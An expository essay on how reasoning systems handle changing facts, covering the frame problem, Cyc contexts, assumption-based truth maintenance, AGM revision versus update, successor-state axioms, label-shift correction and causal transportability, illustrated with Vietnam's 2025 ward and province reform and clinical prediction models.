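Without a default that facts stay the same, somebody would have to write a line for every fact that the reform left alone. McCarthy calls this the *frame problem* in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*. If the actions and features are fixed, people can write out everything that each action leaves unchanged, although it may take a great many lines. If anyone can add features later, the list of what stays unchanged can never be complete. The postulates in theories of belief update include a similar preference for changing as little as possible.

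With this default, the program gives no warning when a change has been left out. If a clerk forgets line 3, the program will wrongly answer "Bình Dương" on 1 July, even though every step of its reasoning will be valid. Rule 5 blocks only province names, so rule 4 can also carry over other statements that the reform made false. If the program has stored that Mù Cả is in the district of Mường Tè, rule 4 carries the district into *New*, where there are no districts. It would also carry over the statement that Lâm Đồng does not border Ho Chi Minh City. An extra rule can fix each of these errors, but only after somebody has noticed it.

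### Cyc and the cost of contexts

Cyc is a large collection of common-sense knowledge that a team led by Doug Lenat wrote by hand as logical statements. According to *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998), the team at first kept everything in one flat collection and found it harder and harder to add new statements. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, they divided it into hundreds of contexts, also called *microtheories*.

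Each context, or microtheory, had a set of assumptions and a set of statements that held under them. Two microtheories could contradict each other, but Hayes (2007) notes in *Context Mereology* that each had to be internally consistent.

By default, a statement could move unchanged from a general context to a more specialized one, such as from sporting events to baseball games. If the new context did not share the statement's assumptions, the program had to add the missing ones to the statement. Lenat imagines a context about infantry combat that assumes everyone mentioned is a man, and in which "almost everyone over 30 has a wife" is true. In a military context without the assumption about men, the statement becomes "almost every man over 30 has a wife". In a context that is not about the military either, it becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

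Contexts let people enter shorter, simpler statements and often find a similar one nearby to copy and edit. Lenat even says that Cyc would not exist without them. But he judges the version built in 1989–91 inadequate, because three kinds of work took too much effort.

Lifting took so much computation that the builders allowed only trivial cases. The rule "if *P* then *Q*" might be in one context and the fact *P* in another. Someone asking about *Q* from a third context would get no answer unless both could be lifted there.

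Spelling out assumptions was slow and, with so little lifting allowed, brought few immediate benefits, so the builders did very little of it. This made it even harder to use lifting more widely, because a program cannot add an assumption that nobody has written down.

Finally, every new statement needed a context, and choosing or creating the right one distracted people from the knowledge they were entering. Careless choices led to wrong answers and then to long searches for the misplaced statement. People who ignored the contexts ended up with a few enormous ones. Smaller contexts need more lifting and make the right one harder to find, while larger ones bring back the problems of the flat collection.

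Much of this work is unnecessary for the Vietnamese reform because a law set the date and official tables listed the changes. Cyc's builders were trying to find the right context for rules such as "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", which have no official boundaries.

By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed reorganizing them along twelve mostly independent dimensions: absolute time, type of time, absolute place, type of place, culture, sophistication or security, granularity (the level of detail), epistemology (for example, whether somebody believes a thing or only wants it), argument preference, topic, justification and "anthropacity". In his scheme, each statement holds in some region of this space, and every region is a context, even if nobody has named it.

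Under this scheme, nobody would have to create a context called *Old*. "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương" would hold in a region that ends on 30 June 2025 along the absolute-time dimension. Directions to the nearest ward office would hold in a small region of absolute place around one depot. Lenat expected this to make lifting less work and help people decide where to put a new statement, but acknowledged that it needed a more complicated logic.

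Labelling a statement with a region doesn't establish whether it holds throughout the region or only somewhere in it. Hayes gives the example of a traveller who says "On April 30 I was in seven states". The traveller was in each state at some time that day, but not all day in any of them. Similarly, "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương" and "Thuận Giao is in Ho Chi Minh City" are each true for part of 2025, but not for the whole year. If both are labelled only "2025", a program that confuses the two readings may put the ward in two provinces at once. Lenat's scheme also records which reading is meant.

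### Conclusions that carry their assumptions

A conclusion needs a context label, just as the statements it came from do. Without one, it will stay in the records when the context changes. A conclusion often rests on several assumptions, which differ depending on how the program reached it.

A *truth maintenance system*, or TMS, is the part of a reasoning program that records which conclusions follow from which statements. Early versions marked each statement as believed or not and kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so they had to work out again what to believe when the context changed. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Each set is minimal, meaning that the statement would no longer follow if any assumption were removed from the set.

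A delivery program might use four assumptions:

- *A*: the customer typed the ward correctly
- *G*: the customer's phone is reporting its location correctly
- *O*: the old administrative division is in force
- *N*: the new administrative division is in force

Either *A* or *G* is enough to establish that a certain parcel is for Thuận Giao.

| Statement | Follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is for Thuận Giao | *A*, or *G* | {*A*}, {*G*} |
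| Its province is Bình Dương | the first statement and *O* | {*A*, *O*}, {*G*, *O*} |
| Its province is Ho Chi Minh City | the first statement and *N* | {*A*, *N*}, {*G*, *N*} |
| Its address includes a district | *O* | {*O*} |

The system gets the second label by adding *O* to each set in the first. Since *O* and *N* cannot both hold, it records {*O*, *N*} as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. It then removes from every label any set that contains both.

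The program chooses a context by selecting a set of assumptions. On 30 June it selects {*A*, *G*, *O*}, and on 1 July {*A*, *G*, *N*}. A statement holds if at least one set in its label is a subset of the selected set. On 1 July, neither {*A*, *O*} nor {*G*, *O*} is a subset, so the answer Bình Dương no longer holds. {*A*, *N*} is a subset, so the answer Ho Chi Minh City holds, and the program doesn't have to derive anything again. If the phone's location turns out to be wrong, the program selects {*A*, *N*}, and the answer still holds because the customer typed the right ward.

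The labels also show which facts depend on the reform. Suppose the company delivers to both provinces from its southern depot. If the program works out the depot from the province, the label for "use the southern depot" has four sets: {*A*, *O*}, {*G*, *O*}, {*A*, *N*} and {*G*, *N*}. If it later finds a rule that assigns Thuận Giao to that depot under any division, the label shrinks to {*A*} and {*G*}, because each of the larger sets contains one of these. The label no longer includes *O* or *N*, so the reform doesn't affect the choice of depot.

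Storing results this way can save a lot of work. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and a slow calculation for each unknown. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 slow calculations. A program that goes back to its most recent choice whenever it gets stuck needs 14. De Kleer shows that eight of those are easy to avoid, leaving six, one for each value of each unknown. Earlier truth maintenance systems could also reuse results, but they could not keep incompatible contexts side by side and compare them.

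De Kleer says that "context switching is free", but this is because the system has already done the work of computing the labels. With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets. No set in a label can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem in combinatorics, a label can contain at most as many sets as there are ways to choose half of the *n* assumptions (rounded down if *n* is odd). That is 252 sets for 10 assumptions, 184,756 for 20 and 155,117,520 for 30.

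Ordinary tasks can also produce very long labels. Suppose a driver's route depends on ten addresses, and either the customer's typed entry or the phone's location is enough to establish each one. The route's label then lists 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal sets of assumptions. With twenty addresses, it lists 1,048,576.

De Kleer recommends his method for problems in which a program has to explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions. A delivery assistant usually needs only today's division and occasionally an earlier one, and dated records can provide both with far less work.

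### Assumptions that nobody has written down

Assumption labels are useful when the phone in Thuận Giao receives an official notice headed "Ho Chi Minh City". Let *M* be the assumption that the notice comes from the local government. If *G*, *O* and *M* are all true, the phone is in both Bình Dương and Ho Chi Minh City, so the system records {*G*, *O*, *M*} as a nogood, meaning that at least one of the three must be false. One possible repair is to give up *O*, which a program that could revise only its position could not do.

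The nogood does not show which assumption to give up. De Kleer faced the same problem in a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. The program assumed that each component was working, and a contradiction narrowed the fault to a few components. The best next measurement was the one that would give the most information about the assumptions still in doubt. The assistant could similarly check notices sent to other phones in Bình Dương.

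However, this works only if *O* is in the label. Whoever entered "Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương" may have thought it needed no assumptions. Its label is then the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the system treats the statement as true in every context. The nogood becomes {*G*, *M*}, and the program has to conclude that the phone's location is wrong or the notice is fake. This is worse than having no record of the province, because the program now rejects something that was right.

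Writing down every assumption is unrealistic. Lenat lists more than twenty for the umbrella rule alone, including that the person has a free hand, that the wind is weaker than a hurricane, and that the person is not already sitting in a cinema, when it is too late to fetch an umbrella. He compares believing that you have found them all to a programmer's belief that he has found the last bug, and concludes that some will always remain unstated.

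McCarthy held the same view from early on. In *Notes on Formalized Contexts*, McCarthy (1986) says that people know only some of a context's assumptions, that there may be infinitely many of them, and that a context with no assumptions is unattainable. He argues in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that a critic with a little ingenuity can usually find a more general context in which any given axiom fails. McCarthy (1996) is blunter in *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, where he writes, "There is no universal context."

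McCarthy's answer is that a program should always be able to step outside its present context, which he calls *transcending* it. If the program believes *p* without qualification, it can rewrite this as ist(*c*₀, *p*), where *c*₀ is the context it has been in all along, and then drop one of the assumptions of *c*₀. People did something like this when they imagined weightlessness long before space travel. McCarthy adds that this wasn't easy, giving the example of Jules Verne, who wrongly thought that travellers to the moon would feel the earth's pull until a turning point and then suddenly feel the moon's.

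An address program may contain the rule "every ward belongs to a district" without a context label, because its designers took the rule for granted. Transcending the context would allow the program to restate the rule as true only while local government has three levels. But the notation can record that condition only after a person or program has thought of it. McCarthy says that when and how a program should transcend its context is "entirely an open subject", so his logic leaves out the step that would be most useful to a system facing an unforeseen change.

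Careful labels also fail if they omit a circumstance that matters. In another of McCarthy's examples, General Electric and the US Air Force both have databases of jet engine prices, and a program has to check whether the Air Force's prices are up to date. The two databases make different assumptions about spare parts and warranties, so their prices for the same engine on the same day can differ although neither is out of date. McCarthy suggests a third context in which the program can state what each price includes, with lifting rules from both databases. Whoever writes those rules has to know about the spare parts. Otherwise, a program that compares only engines and dates will report a price as outdated when it isn't.

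The reform produces similar cases. Whether an old address on a passport is an error depends on when the government issued the passport, and a program that records only the place and today's date cannot represent that. Adding the date of issue solves this problem, but a form about a past sale also requires the date of the sale. Both dates are easy to add once a wrong answer reveals that they are missing. Lenat expects people to discover most unstated assumptions this way.

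Hayes doubts that there is a single useful idea of context. Whatever is true throughout a period of time is true in each part of it. But if *c* is a document, ist(*c*, *p*) means only that the document contains the assertion *p*, which may be false or contradict other assertions in it. The National Statistics Office's conversion table was a document in this sense, and changing the date could not correct its wrong ward codes. A program that had used the table would have to withdraw those codes and then find everything it had derived from them.

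## Revising beliefs, updating them, and working out the consequences

A nogood shows that at least one of its assumptions is false, but not which one to give up. For example, if a ward's code is not the one a program expected, the program may have misread the statistics office's table, or the table may be wrong. Theories of belief change are attempts to specify which choices are reasonable.

### The AGM postulates

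The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents someone's beliefs as a set *K* of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. Cn(*X*) stands for all the logical consequences of *X*. *Expansion* adds a sentence *p* and removes nothing:

*K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*})

If *K* contains "not *p*" (written ¬*p*), expansion produces a contradiction, from which every sentence follows. *Revision*, written *K* ∗ *p*, also adds *p* but removes whatever it must to avoid this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates:

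| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The result contains *p*. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | Revision adds only what follows from *K* and *p* together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If *p* is compatible with *K*, no belief is lost. |
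| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is | Only a contradictory *p* gives a contradictory result. |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | The wording of *p* makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates cover learning two things together. If *q* is compatible with *K* ∗ *p*, then revising by "*p* and *q*" gives the same result as revising by *p* and then adding *q*.

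The postulates are based on *minimal change*, which means giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Sometimes giving up either of two beliefs would be enough, so the theory also needs a ranking to choose between them. Gärdenfors called this ranking *epistemic entrenchment*. The least entrenched beliefs are given up first, and a law of nature is usually more entrenched than a single observation.

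The ranking can also cover possible worlds. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds she finds most plausible. When she learns *p*, she comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where *p* is true. Every AGM revision corresponds to a ranking of this kind.

The postulates allow some very large changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation that satisfies them even though it discards everything except the new sentence *p* and its consequences whenever *p* contradicts an old belief. An assistant that worked this way would discard its belief that Mù Cả is in Lai Châu when it was told that Thuận Giao is in Ho Chi Minh City. Rohit Parikh and others therefore added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new sentence.

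### Updating each possible world separately

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the AGM postulates do not suit a changing world. One of their examples is the database instruction "increase Joe's salary by 5%", which does not mean the old salary was an error.

Their operation, *update*, is written *K* ⋄ *p*. Someone who is unsure about the present state of things has several possible worlds in mind, and any of them could be the one that has just changed. Update takes each world *w* in turn, finds the smallest change to it that makes *p* true, and collects the results:

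worlds(*K* ⋄ *p*) = the union, over every *w* in worlds(*K*), of the *p*-worlds closest to *w*

Each world has its own ranking of which others are close to it, while revision uses one ranking for the whole set of beliefs. One of Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight postulates expresses the difference by making update distribute over "or":

(*K*₁ or *K*₂) ⋄ *p* is equivalent to (*K*₁ ⋄ *p*) or (*K*₂ ⋄ *p*)

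Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* describes a database that lists Fred's salary as $40,000 and his job level as *N*, but does not show whether he works in Purchasing or Finance. The database is then updated with his new salary of $50,000. In Purchasing, raises are common and promotions are rare, so the closest world leaves him at level *N*. In Finance, a raise that large comes only with a promotion, so the closest world puts him at *N* + 1. The updated database still does not show Fred's department, but it implies a job level for each possible department.

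### The book and the magazine

In the standard example, someone knows that a book or a magazine, but not both, is on a table. She then learns that the book is there. This is revision if someone told her which of the two it was, and update if someone has put the book there since.

| World before | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Only the book | Only the book |
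| Only the magazine is on the table | Ruled out | Both |

In the revision, "the book is on the table" is compatible with everything she believes. Under vacuity, she therefore keeps all her beliefs, including that exactly one of the two items is on the table, and concludes that the magazine is not on the table.

The update makes the smallest change to each world that puts the book on the table. In the magazine-only world, it adds the book and leaves the magazine where it was. The other world already has the book, so it stays the same. She now knows that the book is on the table but not whether the magazine is. She no longer believes that exactly one of them is there, although the new sentence did not contradict that belief.

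She might be able to infer more. If somebody has just put the book down, it presumably wasn't on the table before, so the magazine was, and now both are there. Update doesn't produce this conclusion because its only input is "the book is on the table", not how it got there.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, gives an example without this complication. Two closed rooms, A and B, have motion-activated lights. An observer believes that both lights are on or both are off. If a photograph shows the light on in room B, he should conclude that it is on in room A too. If he instead sees a robot enter room B, he knows that the light there is now on, but the robot might have switched it on, so the light in room A could be on or off.

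### Three readings of one message

Suppose the delivery assistant places Thuận Giao in Bình Dương and receives the message "Thuận Giao is in Ho Chi Minh City". The message could be a correction, news of a change, or a reminder that the date has changed. In the first two cases, the assistant has only undated facts about the present and a separate record for March. In the third, it has the dated rows for the whole reform, but its clock stopped on 30 June 2025.

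| Belief before the message | Correction | News of a change | Reminder of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thuận Giao is in Bình Dương | Ho Chi Minh City | Ho Chi Minh City | Ho Chi Minh City |
| Thuận Giao was in Bình Dương on 1 March 2025 | Ho Chi Minh City | Stays | Stays |
| The other wards of Bình Dương are in Bình Dương | Stays | Depends on what happened | Ho Chi Minh City |
| Written addresses include a district | Stays | Depends on what happened | No longer true |
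| Mù Cả is in Lai Châu | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Today is 30 June 2025 | Stays | Stays | 1 July or later |

The correction reaches into the past if the assistant believes that no boundary has moved since March.

When the assistant learns of a change, it can keep its beliefs about March, but it still doesn't know how much else has changed. If it assumes that as few facts changed as possible, it will conclude that only one ward was transferred to another province and wrongly believe that every other ward is still in Bình Dương.

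Boutilier proposes a better method, in which the program finds the most plausible event that could have caused what it observed, then predicts that event's other effects. If a truck is late at a warehouse and the most likely cause is snow on Route 1, the program also expects delays to the other trucks on that route. If one of those arrives on time, the program has to withdraw the explanation. An assistant with a description of provincial mergers could similarly explain the message by a merger and conclude that all of Bình Dương's wards have moved. However, someone must first have included mergers among the possible events and ranked them as more likely than the transfer of a single ward.

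When the message is a reminder, the assistant already has the correct facts for both periods. The message, the dated rows and the clock cannot all be right, so if the assistant trusts the message and the rows, it must conclude that the clock has the wrong date. Once it corrects the date, it can use the new rows without changing any of them. The message shows only that the date is 1 July or later.

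Adding dates to sentences also changes the relationship between revision and update. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, argue that revision needs sentences whose truth does not change, but that the world itself can change. If a block is on the table at time 0 and is later moved, "the block is on the table" becomes false, but "at time 0 the block is on the table" stays true. When they replaced every sentence *p* in a system that performs update with a family of sentences of the form "*p* is true at time *m*", the system came very close to meeting the requirements for AGM revision. It lacked only a ranking that compares every pair of possibilities, which some versions of revision do not need.

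Much of the difference between revision and update comes from how people write the facts down. Adding "since 1 July 2025" to the message would show that it was not correcting the record for March.

### Working out what an action changes

Update uses the closest worlds but does not define what makes one world closer than another. To determine this, a program needs to know what each action does. The *situation calculus* is a logical notation for describing the effects of actions, in which do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. Teaching slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the rules that dropping a fragile object breaks it, that a bomb exploding next to an object breaks it, and that repairing an object makes it unbroken.

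These rules do not show whether a broken vase is still broken after somebody paints the wall. The problem of specifying what stays the same after a change is called the frame problem. The program with the contexts *Old* and *New* handled it with a default.

A program can do without the default if it has a list of the actions that could cause each kind of change. In an example from *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, a robot stops holding an object only by putting it down, so the robot must still be holding the object after any other action. In *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, Reiter (1991) combined this idea with rules about effects to get one *successor-state axiom* for each feature. A feature holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false.

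For the province of a ward, suppose the only relevant actions are transferring a ward to another province and merging one province into another. Ward *w* is in province *p* after action *a*, written In(*w*, *p*, do(*a*, *s*)), if and only if at least one of these is true:

- *a* = transfer(*w*, *p*)
- *a* = merge(*q*, *p*) and In(*w*, *q*, *s*), for some province *q*
- In(*w*, *p*, *s*), and *a* is neither transfer(*w*, *r*) nor merge(*p*, *r*) for any other province *r*

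After merge(Bình Dương, Ho Chi Minh City), the condition about mergers puts Thuận Giao in Ho Chi Minh City. Mù Cả remains in Lai Châu because the action neither transferred it nor merged its province into another. The same axiom covers every other ward, so none needs its own rule.

However, this works only if the list of actions is complete. Reiter's subtitle calls it "a simple solution (sometimes)", and *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* explains that he concentrates on cases where the known effects cover every way the changes could happen. The reform also divided 441 old wards, but the list above has no action for that, so the program would still record all 441 as existing.

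Applying a short axiom can still take a lot of computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that successor-state axioms solve the problem of writing down what stays the same, but says they don't solve the separate problem of inferring it. To list every ward's province after a merger, a program would have to apply the axiom to all 10,035 bottom-level units, even if the merger affected almost none of them.

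The merger also gave Ho Chi Minh City a border with Lâm Đồng, although the axiom does not mention borders. Deriving indirect effects like this one is called the *ramification problem*. Here it is enough to define two provinces as sharing a border if a ward in one touches a ward in the other. The program can then recompute the borders after each action from the province each ward belongs to.

Other connections are harder because a logical rule does not show which fact causes the other. Suppose a program has the rule that the province on a parcel label must match the ward's province. If a merger changes the ward's province, the label should change, but if a clerk prints the wrong province on the label, the ward's province should stay the same. Both cases break the rule in the same way, so the program needs separate information about which fact to change.

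### Objections to belief update

To compare revising beliefs with updating them, Friedman and Halpern modeled possible histories instead of single moments and ranked them by plausibility. They found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update "depends on several strong assumptions", including a preference for histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible.

Friedman and Halpern illustrate this with a woman who parks her car outside her house with a full tank. She goes indoors, comes out to find the car where she left it, and a little later notices that the tank is no longer full. She might reasonably suspect that her husband borrowed the car while she was indoors. But that history has something unusual happening early, so update ranks it below one in which the car never moved and the fuel disappeared just before she checked. Friedman and Halpern grant that this result partly depends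 on how they represent update, since Katsuno and Mendelzon did not describe sequences of changes. They still consider it the most straightforward reading of the theory.

An assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose it records a delivery in Thuận Giao on 10 July and first hears on 20 July that the ward is in Ho Chi Minh City. Under this version of update, it would conclude that the ward moved after 10 July. It would then put the wrong province on an invoice dated 3 July.

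Both revision and update also assume that an observation carries no information beyond its content. In Friedman and Halpern's counterexample, a hiker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston has probably also learned that cable television is available in Nepal. Neither operation, as it stands, can handle irreversible changes, such as a death or a vase breaking.

Other researchers doubt the update postulates. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi (1999) compared ten concrete update operations from the literature and found that most of them violated most of the postulates. They argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable, but they still considered only two of the ten operations satisfactory.

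### How close revision and update are

Revision and update have more in common than the example of the book and the magazine suggests. Bonanno compares their axioms and finds that six of the eight for revision also hold for update. The other two are stronger versions of axioms for a form of update that ranks all worlds by closeness. For example, update has to preserve every old belief when the person already believes the new sentence, while revision has to preserve them whenever the new sentence is merely compatible with her beliefs.

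This makes revision a special case of update, as long as the initial beliefs are fixed. Pavlos Peppas and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in a different way. In the book example, update gives the same answer as revision if the book-only world counts as the closest to the magazine-only world. The axioms allow this measure of closeness, though it is odd because getting from one world to the other means moving two objects instead of one.

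The restriction to fixed beliefs matters because, with the same measure of closeness, someone who knew that only the magazine was on the table would conclude that putting down a book made the magazine vanish.

The axioms do not mention time, so Bonanno regards the usual contrast between a static and a changing world as only an interpretation of them. He argues that both sets of axioms can describe what a person believes on a *supposition*, which is different from learning something. In his example, he believes that his colleague Louis is afraid of social gatherings and stayed away from a party. If he supposes that Louis went, he expects that Louis was anxious and left early. If he learned that Louis did go, he would need an explanation, and might doubt that Louis was afraid of parties at all. Programs that receive messages about the world have to handle learning, so on this view they may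 need a different theory, perhaps one in which every sentence has a date.

### What these theories take as given

All these operations start from explicit beliefs. AGM even assumes that a person believes every consequence of what she believes, which no one does. Isaac Levi therefore took *K* to be what she is committed to believing. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs, and only experiments can show whether an edited model meets these standards.

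The theories also require information about which beliefs depend on which others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob doesn't. Before the news, they would have given the same answers to every question about the party and Smith, so their answers could not have shown how either would revise his beliefs.

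Finally, somebody has to supply and update the ranking of what to give up. Suppose the assistant ranks its dated rows above its clock. If a message shows that they cannot both be right, it gives up the clock's date. But if a phone network had confirmed that date a minute earlier, it might do better to keep the date and doubt the rows. In AGM, learning something that one already believes changes nothing, so the confirmation could not affect the choice. Friedman and Halpern use an abstract version of this case to argue that revision must depend on more than the set of beliefs. Later theories let new evidence change the ranking, but they still need an initial ranking.

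## Moving a trained predictor to a new place

For one kind of move, replacing a single number is provably enough to update a model that learned from examples, even though the model has no explicit list of beliefs to revise.

### When only the frequencies differ

Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate whether a patient has a certain disease, which 10% of its patients have. A screening clinic then adopts the model, but only 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease. The model is a *classifier*. It takes a description *x* of a case, such as symptoms and test results, and gives a probability to each possible class *y*, here "ill" and "healthy". By Bayes' rule,

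*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term *p*(*x* | *y*) is how often patients in class *y* have the symptoms and results *x*, and *p*(*y*) is how common the class is. If the disease looks the same in both places, *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same, and the clinic only has to replace the old frequencies:

new *p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ old *p*(*y* | *x*) × new *p*(*y*) / old *p*(*y*)

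If the model's output for a patient is 0.60, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.01/0.10 = 0.06 for "ill" and 0.40 × 0.99/0.90 = 0.44 for "healthy". Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.12 and 0.88. An output of 0.60 at the hospital therefore becomes 0.12 at the clinic. The symptoms are equally strong evidence of illness in both places, but the probability is lower at the clinic because far fewer of its patients are ill.

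This update doesn't require changing the weights, so it is about as close as a learned model comes to editing the single line that gives today's date. Researchers use the terms *prior shift* and *label shift* when only the class frequencies change. This can also happen without a move. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of an outbreak, when a classifier's results should change because the disease has become more common.

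The correction works only if both places have the same classes. Suppose the delivery company trained a model before July 2025 to recognize wards in badly typed addresses. The model has no class for Phường Sài Gòn, which did not exist yet, so its old frequency is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The company needs new examples, or a table that converts old wards to new ones.

### Estimating the new frequency

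The clinic may not know how common the disease is among its patients, but it can estimate this from *unlabelled* cases, meaning patients without a confirmed diagnosis. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites two standard methods for this, from 2002 and 2018.

The 2018 method uses the model's known error rates. Suppose that at the hospital, the model flagged 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a share *π* of the clinic's patients is ill, the model should flag

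0.80 × *π* + 0.10 × (1 − *π*)

of them. If it flags 10.7%, then *π* = (0.107 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.01, or 1%.

This takes a lot of patients when the disease is rare. Among 1,000 patients, the model should flag about 107, but chance typically moves that number by about 10. Ten extra flags raise the estimate by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the frequency the clinic is trying to measure. With 100,000 patients, the typical error falls to about 0.14 points.

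The 2002 method starts with the old frequency, corrects every output with the formula, and takes the average corrected output as its next estimate of the frequency. It repeats the correction with each new estimate until the estimate settles. The result depends on the model's probabilities having been accurate in the old place.

Both methods rely on *p*(*x* | *y*) staying the same, an assumption that *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) also makes. Suppose instead that the disease is as common at the clinic as at the hospital, but people come in earlier, with milder symptoms, so the model flags only 40% of those who are ill. It flags 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 13% of all patients. The clinic estimates the frequency as (0.13 − 0.10)/0.70, or 4.3%, and the correction lowers the output of 0.60 to 0.38. The true frequency is still 10%, so the correction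 causes the model to miss even more ill patients than it already did.

The estimate can also be too high. If 1% of patients are ill but the clinic's laboratory equipment makes the model flag 20% of healthy ones, the estimate is 15%. The clinic can't tell from the share of flagged patients alone that anything is wrong, because some frequency of the disease would explain that share. The clinic has to establish the true diagnosis for at least some patients.

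### Marking which mechanisms differ

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general way to work out what a move requires. In *External Validity* (2015), they call a causal effect *transportable* if researchers can take it from experiments in one population and apply it to another where they can only observe. They represent what they know about the two populations in a *selection diagram*, an ordinary causal diagram with extra nodes marked *S*. An arrow from *A* to *B* in a causal diagram means that *A* directly affects *B*. An arrow from *S* to a variable means that whatever determines that variable may differ between the populations.

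Suppose researchers test a drug in one city and want to know how well it would work in another, where people are older. The diagram has four arrows:

- age → taking the drug
- age → recovery
- taking the drug → recovery
- *S* → age

There is no arrow from *S* to recovery. By leaving it out, the researchers claim that people of the same age respond to the drug in the same way in both cities. The transport formula is then

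*P*\*(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ *P*(recovery | do(drug), age) × *P*\*(age), summed over all ages

*P* refers to the first city and *P*\* to the second. do(drug) means the experimenters give people the drug, rather than observing those who chose to take it. If 80% of people under 60 and 40% of older people recover with the drug, and three quarters of the first city is under 60, the recovery rate there is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70%. If only a quarter of the second city is under 60, its rate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 50%. The only new measurement the researchers needed was the ages of people in the second city, and they could reuse the rest of the trial.

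If the diagram also had an arrow from *S* to recovery, that formula would not hold, and they would have to measure recovery again in the second city. The class-frequency correction depends on a similar assumption. Its diagram has arrows from *S* to disease and from disease to symptoms, but none from *S* to symptoms. The correction does not hold for the clinic whose patients came in earlier, because its diagram needs an arrow from *S* to symptoms.

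Some differences between two places need no correction. In one diagram in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the populations have the same age distribution, but a measured variable, such as a language test score, depends on age differently in each. If the score has no effect on recovery, the trial's result carries over unchanged, and adjusting for the difference in scores would introduce an error. In another diagram, the populations differ in how a variable depends on the treatment. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, and lowers it by different amounts in the two cities, researchers have to measure the drug's effect on blood pressure again, but can reuse what they know about how blood pressure affects recovery.

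*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure guaranteed to produce a formula whenever the effect is transportable, provided the diagram is right. Somebody has to decide where to put each *S*, and leaving out an arrow does the same harm as leaving an assumption out of one of de Kleer's labels.

### Clinical models at other hospitals

Studies of clinical models usually report *AUROC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the class-frequency correction raises or lowers all the scores but keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. If a model's AUROC really falls at a new hospital, something other than the condition's frequency has changed.

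*Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports a model that predicts deaths among 1,782 patients at four hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.769 on the patients used to build it. The researchers then rebuilt the model four times, each time leaving out one hospital and testing the model there. The AUROC across these tests was 0.753. This fall is small, and some of it would have occurred without any move, because models do better on the patients they learned from. At one of the hospitals, with 443 patients, the AUROC was 0.777. About 43% of patients died at that hospital, and about the same share died at the other three combined, so the frequency correction would have changed the predictions there very little.

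This was an easy move, between hospitals in a single city. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists a model by Lin and colleagues for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 at an outside hospital. The review attributes the drop to a different mix of patients. Another model, by Wardi and colleagues, reached about 0.82 at an outside site after further training on that site's data.

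According to *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, AUROC often falls by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 at outside hospitals, possibly because of differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and the way staff work. A few such differences can be corrected with a single fact. If one hospital reports creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and another uses micromoles per litre, the program can multiply the first hospital's values by 88.4 to match the second's. No single conversion corrects for differences in when doctors order a test, and a model may have learned to treat the order itself as a sign of illness.

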